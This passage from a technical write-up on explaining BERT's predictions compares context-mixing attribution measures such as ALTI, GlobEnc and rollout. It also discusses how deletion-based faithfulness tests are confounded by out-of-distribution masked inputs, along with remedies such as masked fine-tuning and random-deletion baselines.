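Whether a measure accounts for direction makes a large difference when a text contains many tokens. Suppose a token's own vector has length 2.2, and 100 other tokens each add a vector of length 0.05, all perpendicular to it and to one another. The other tokens' vectors sum to a vector of length 0.5, so the context-mixing ratio is 18.5%, about the average for BERT-base. Their separate lengths add up to 5, so a measure based on those lengths gives the other tokens 69% of the total and the token itself 31%. ALTI with the L2 norm gives the token itself 97%.

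Rollout magnifies this difference. If a token's own position kept 31% of the weight in each of 12 layers, almost none would remain along that path, whereas 97% per layer would leave about 69%. Length scores may therefore make the text look far more mixed than it is, and by the last layer the token scores would barely reflect where information came from. GlobEnc also adds up separate lengths, so the second normalization wouldn't help.

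This can't be the whole explanation. It predicts a larger advantage for distance on long texts, but replacing length with L2 distance helped slightly less on the long IMDB reviews than on SST-2. Outlier coordinates, ALTI's clipping, and ALTI's rule that each row sums to one probably contribute too.

### Texts the model was never trained on

Every deletion test relies on the model's response to damaged text. If a review loses half its words and the predicted probability drops, the drop alone doesn't show whether the model lost the evidence it was using or is reacting to a text unlike anything in its training. A method could even score higher by picking words whose removal makes a sentence ungrammatical.

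Mask tokens reduce the problem for BERT but don't remove it. BERT's pretraining replaces about 12% of tokens with masks, but the tests replace far more. Modarressi and colleagues masked 90% of tokens when they kept only the top 10%. Fine-tuning for classification also normally uses complete texts, so the classifier on top of BERT may never have been trained on masked text.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* describes another way to remove tokens, which blocks attention to them and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one. The remaining words keep their original positions, which they wouldn't after deletion. Another method fills the gaps with plausible words from a pre-trained BERT or RoBERTa and combines the classifier's predictions over them. The text then looks natural, but the result also depends on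 which words BERT or RoBERTa suggests.

Value Zeroing does not change the input text, but it creates unusual vectors inside the model. If a token receives 90% of a head's attention, setting its value vector to zero leaves only the remaining 10% of the weights contributing to the head's output. Blocking attention to that token and rescaling the other weights would multiply them by ten.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that existing remedies take a lot of computation and rely on substitute models, which may not work like the original. They instead include masked texts in fine-tuning, so that masking no longer produces unfamiliar input. This makes the deletion test more trustworthy for the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't help explain an existing model that can't be retrained.

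A safeguard that takes less work is to delete the same number of randomly chosen tokens and report the resulting drop in probability alongside the others. If random deletion lowers the probability by 0.10 and deleting a method's top tokens lowers it by 0.30, the extra 0.20 is better evidence for the method than the full 0.30. This comparison still assumes that deleting random words disturbs the sentence as much as deleting top-ranked ones. Measuring the cue's share avoids the problem because the model reads the original sentence, but it requires sentences where one known word determines the answer, which rules out most texts.
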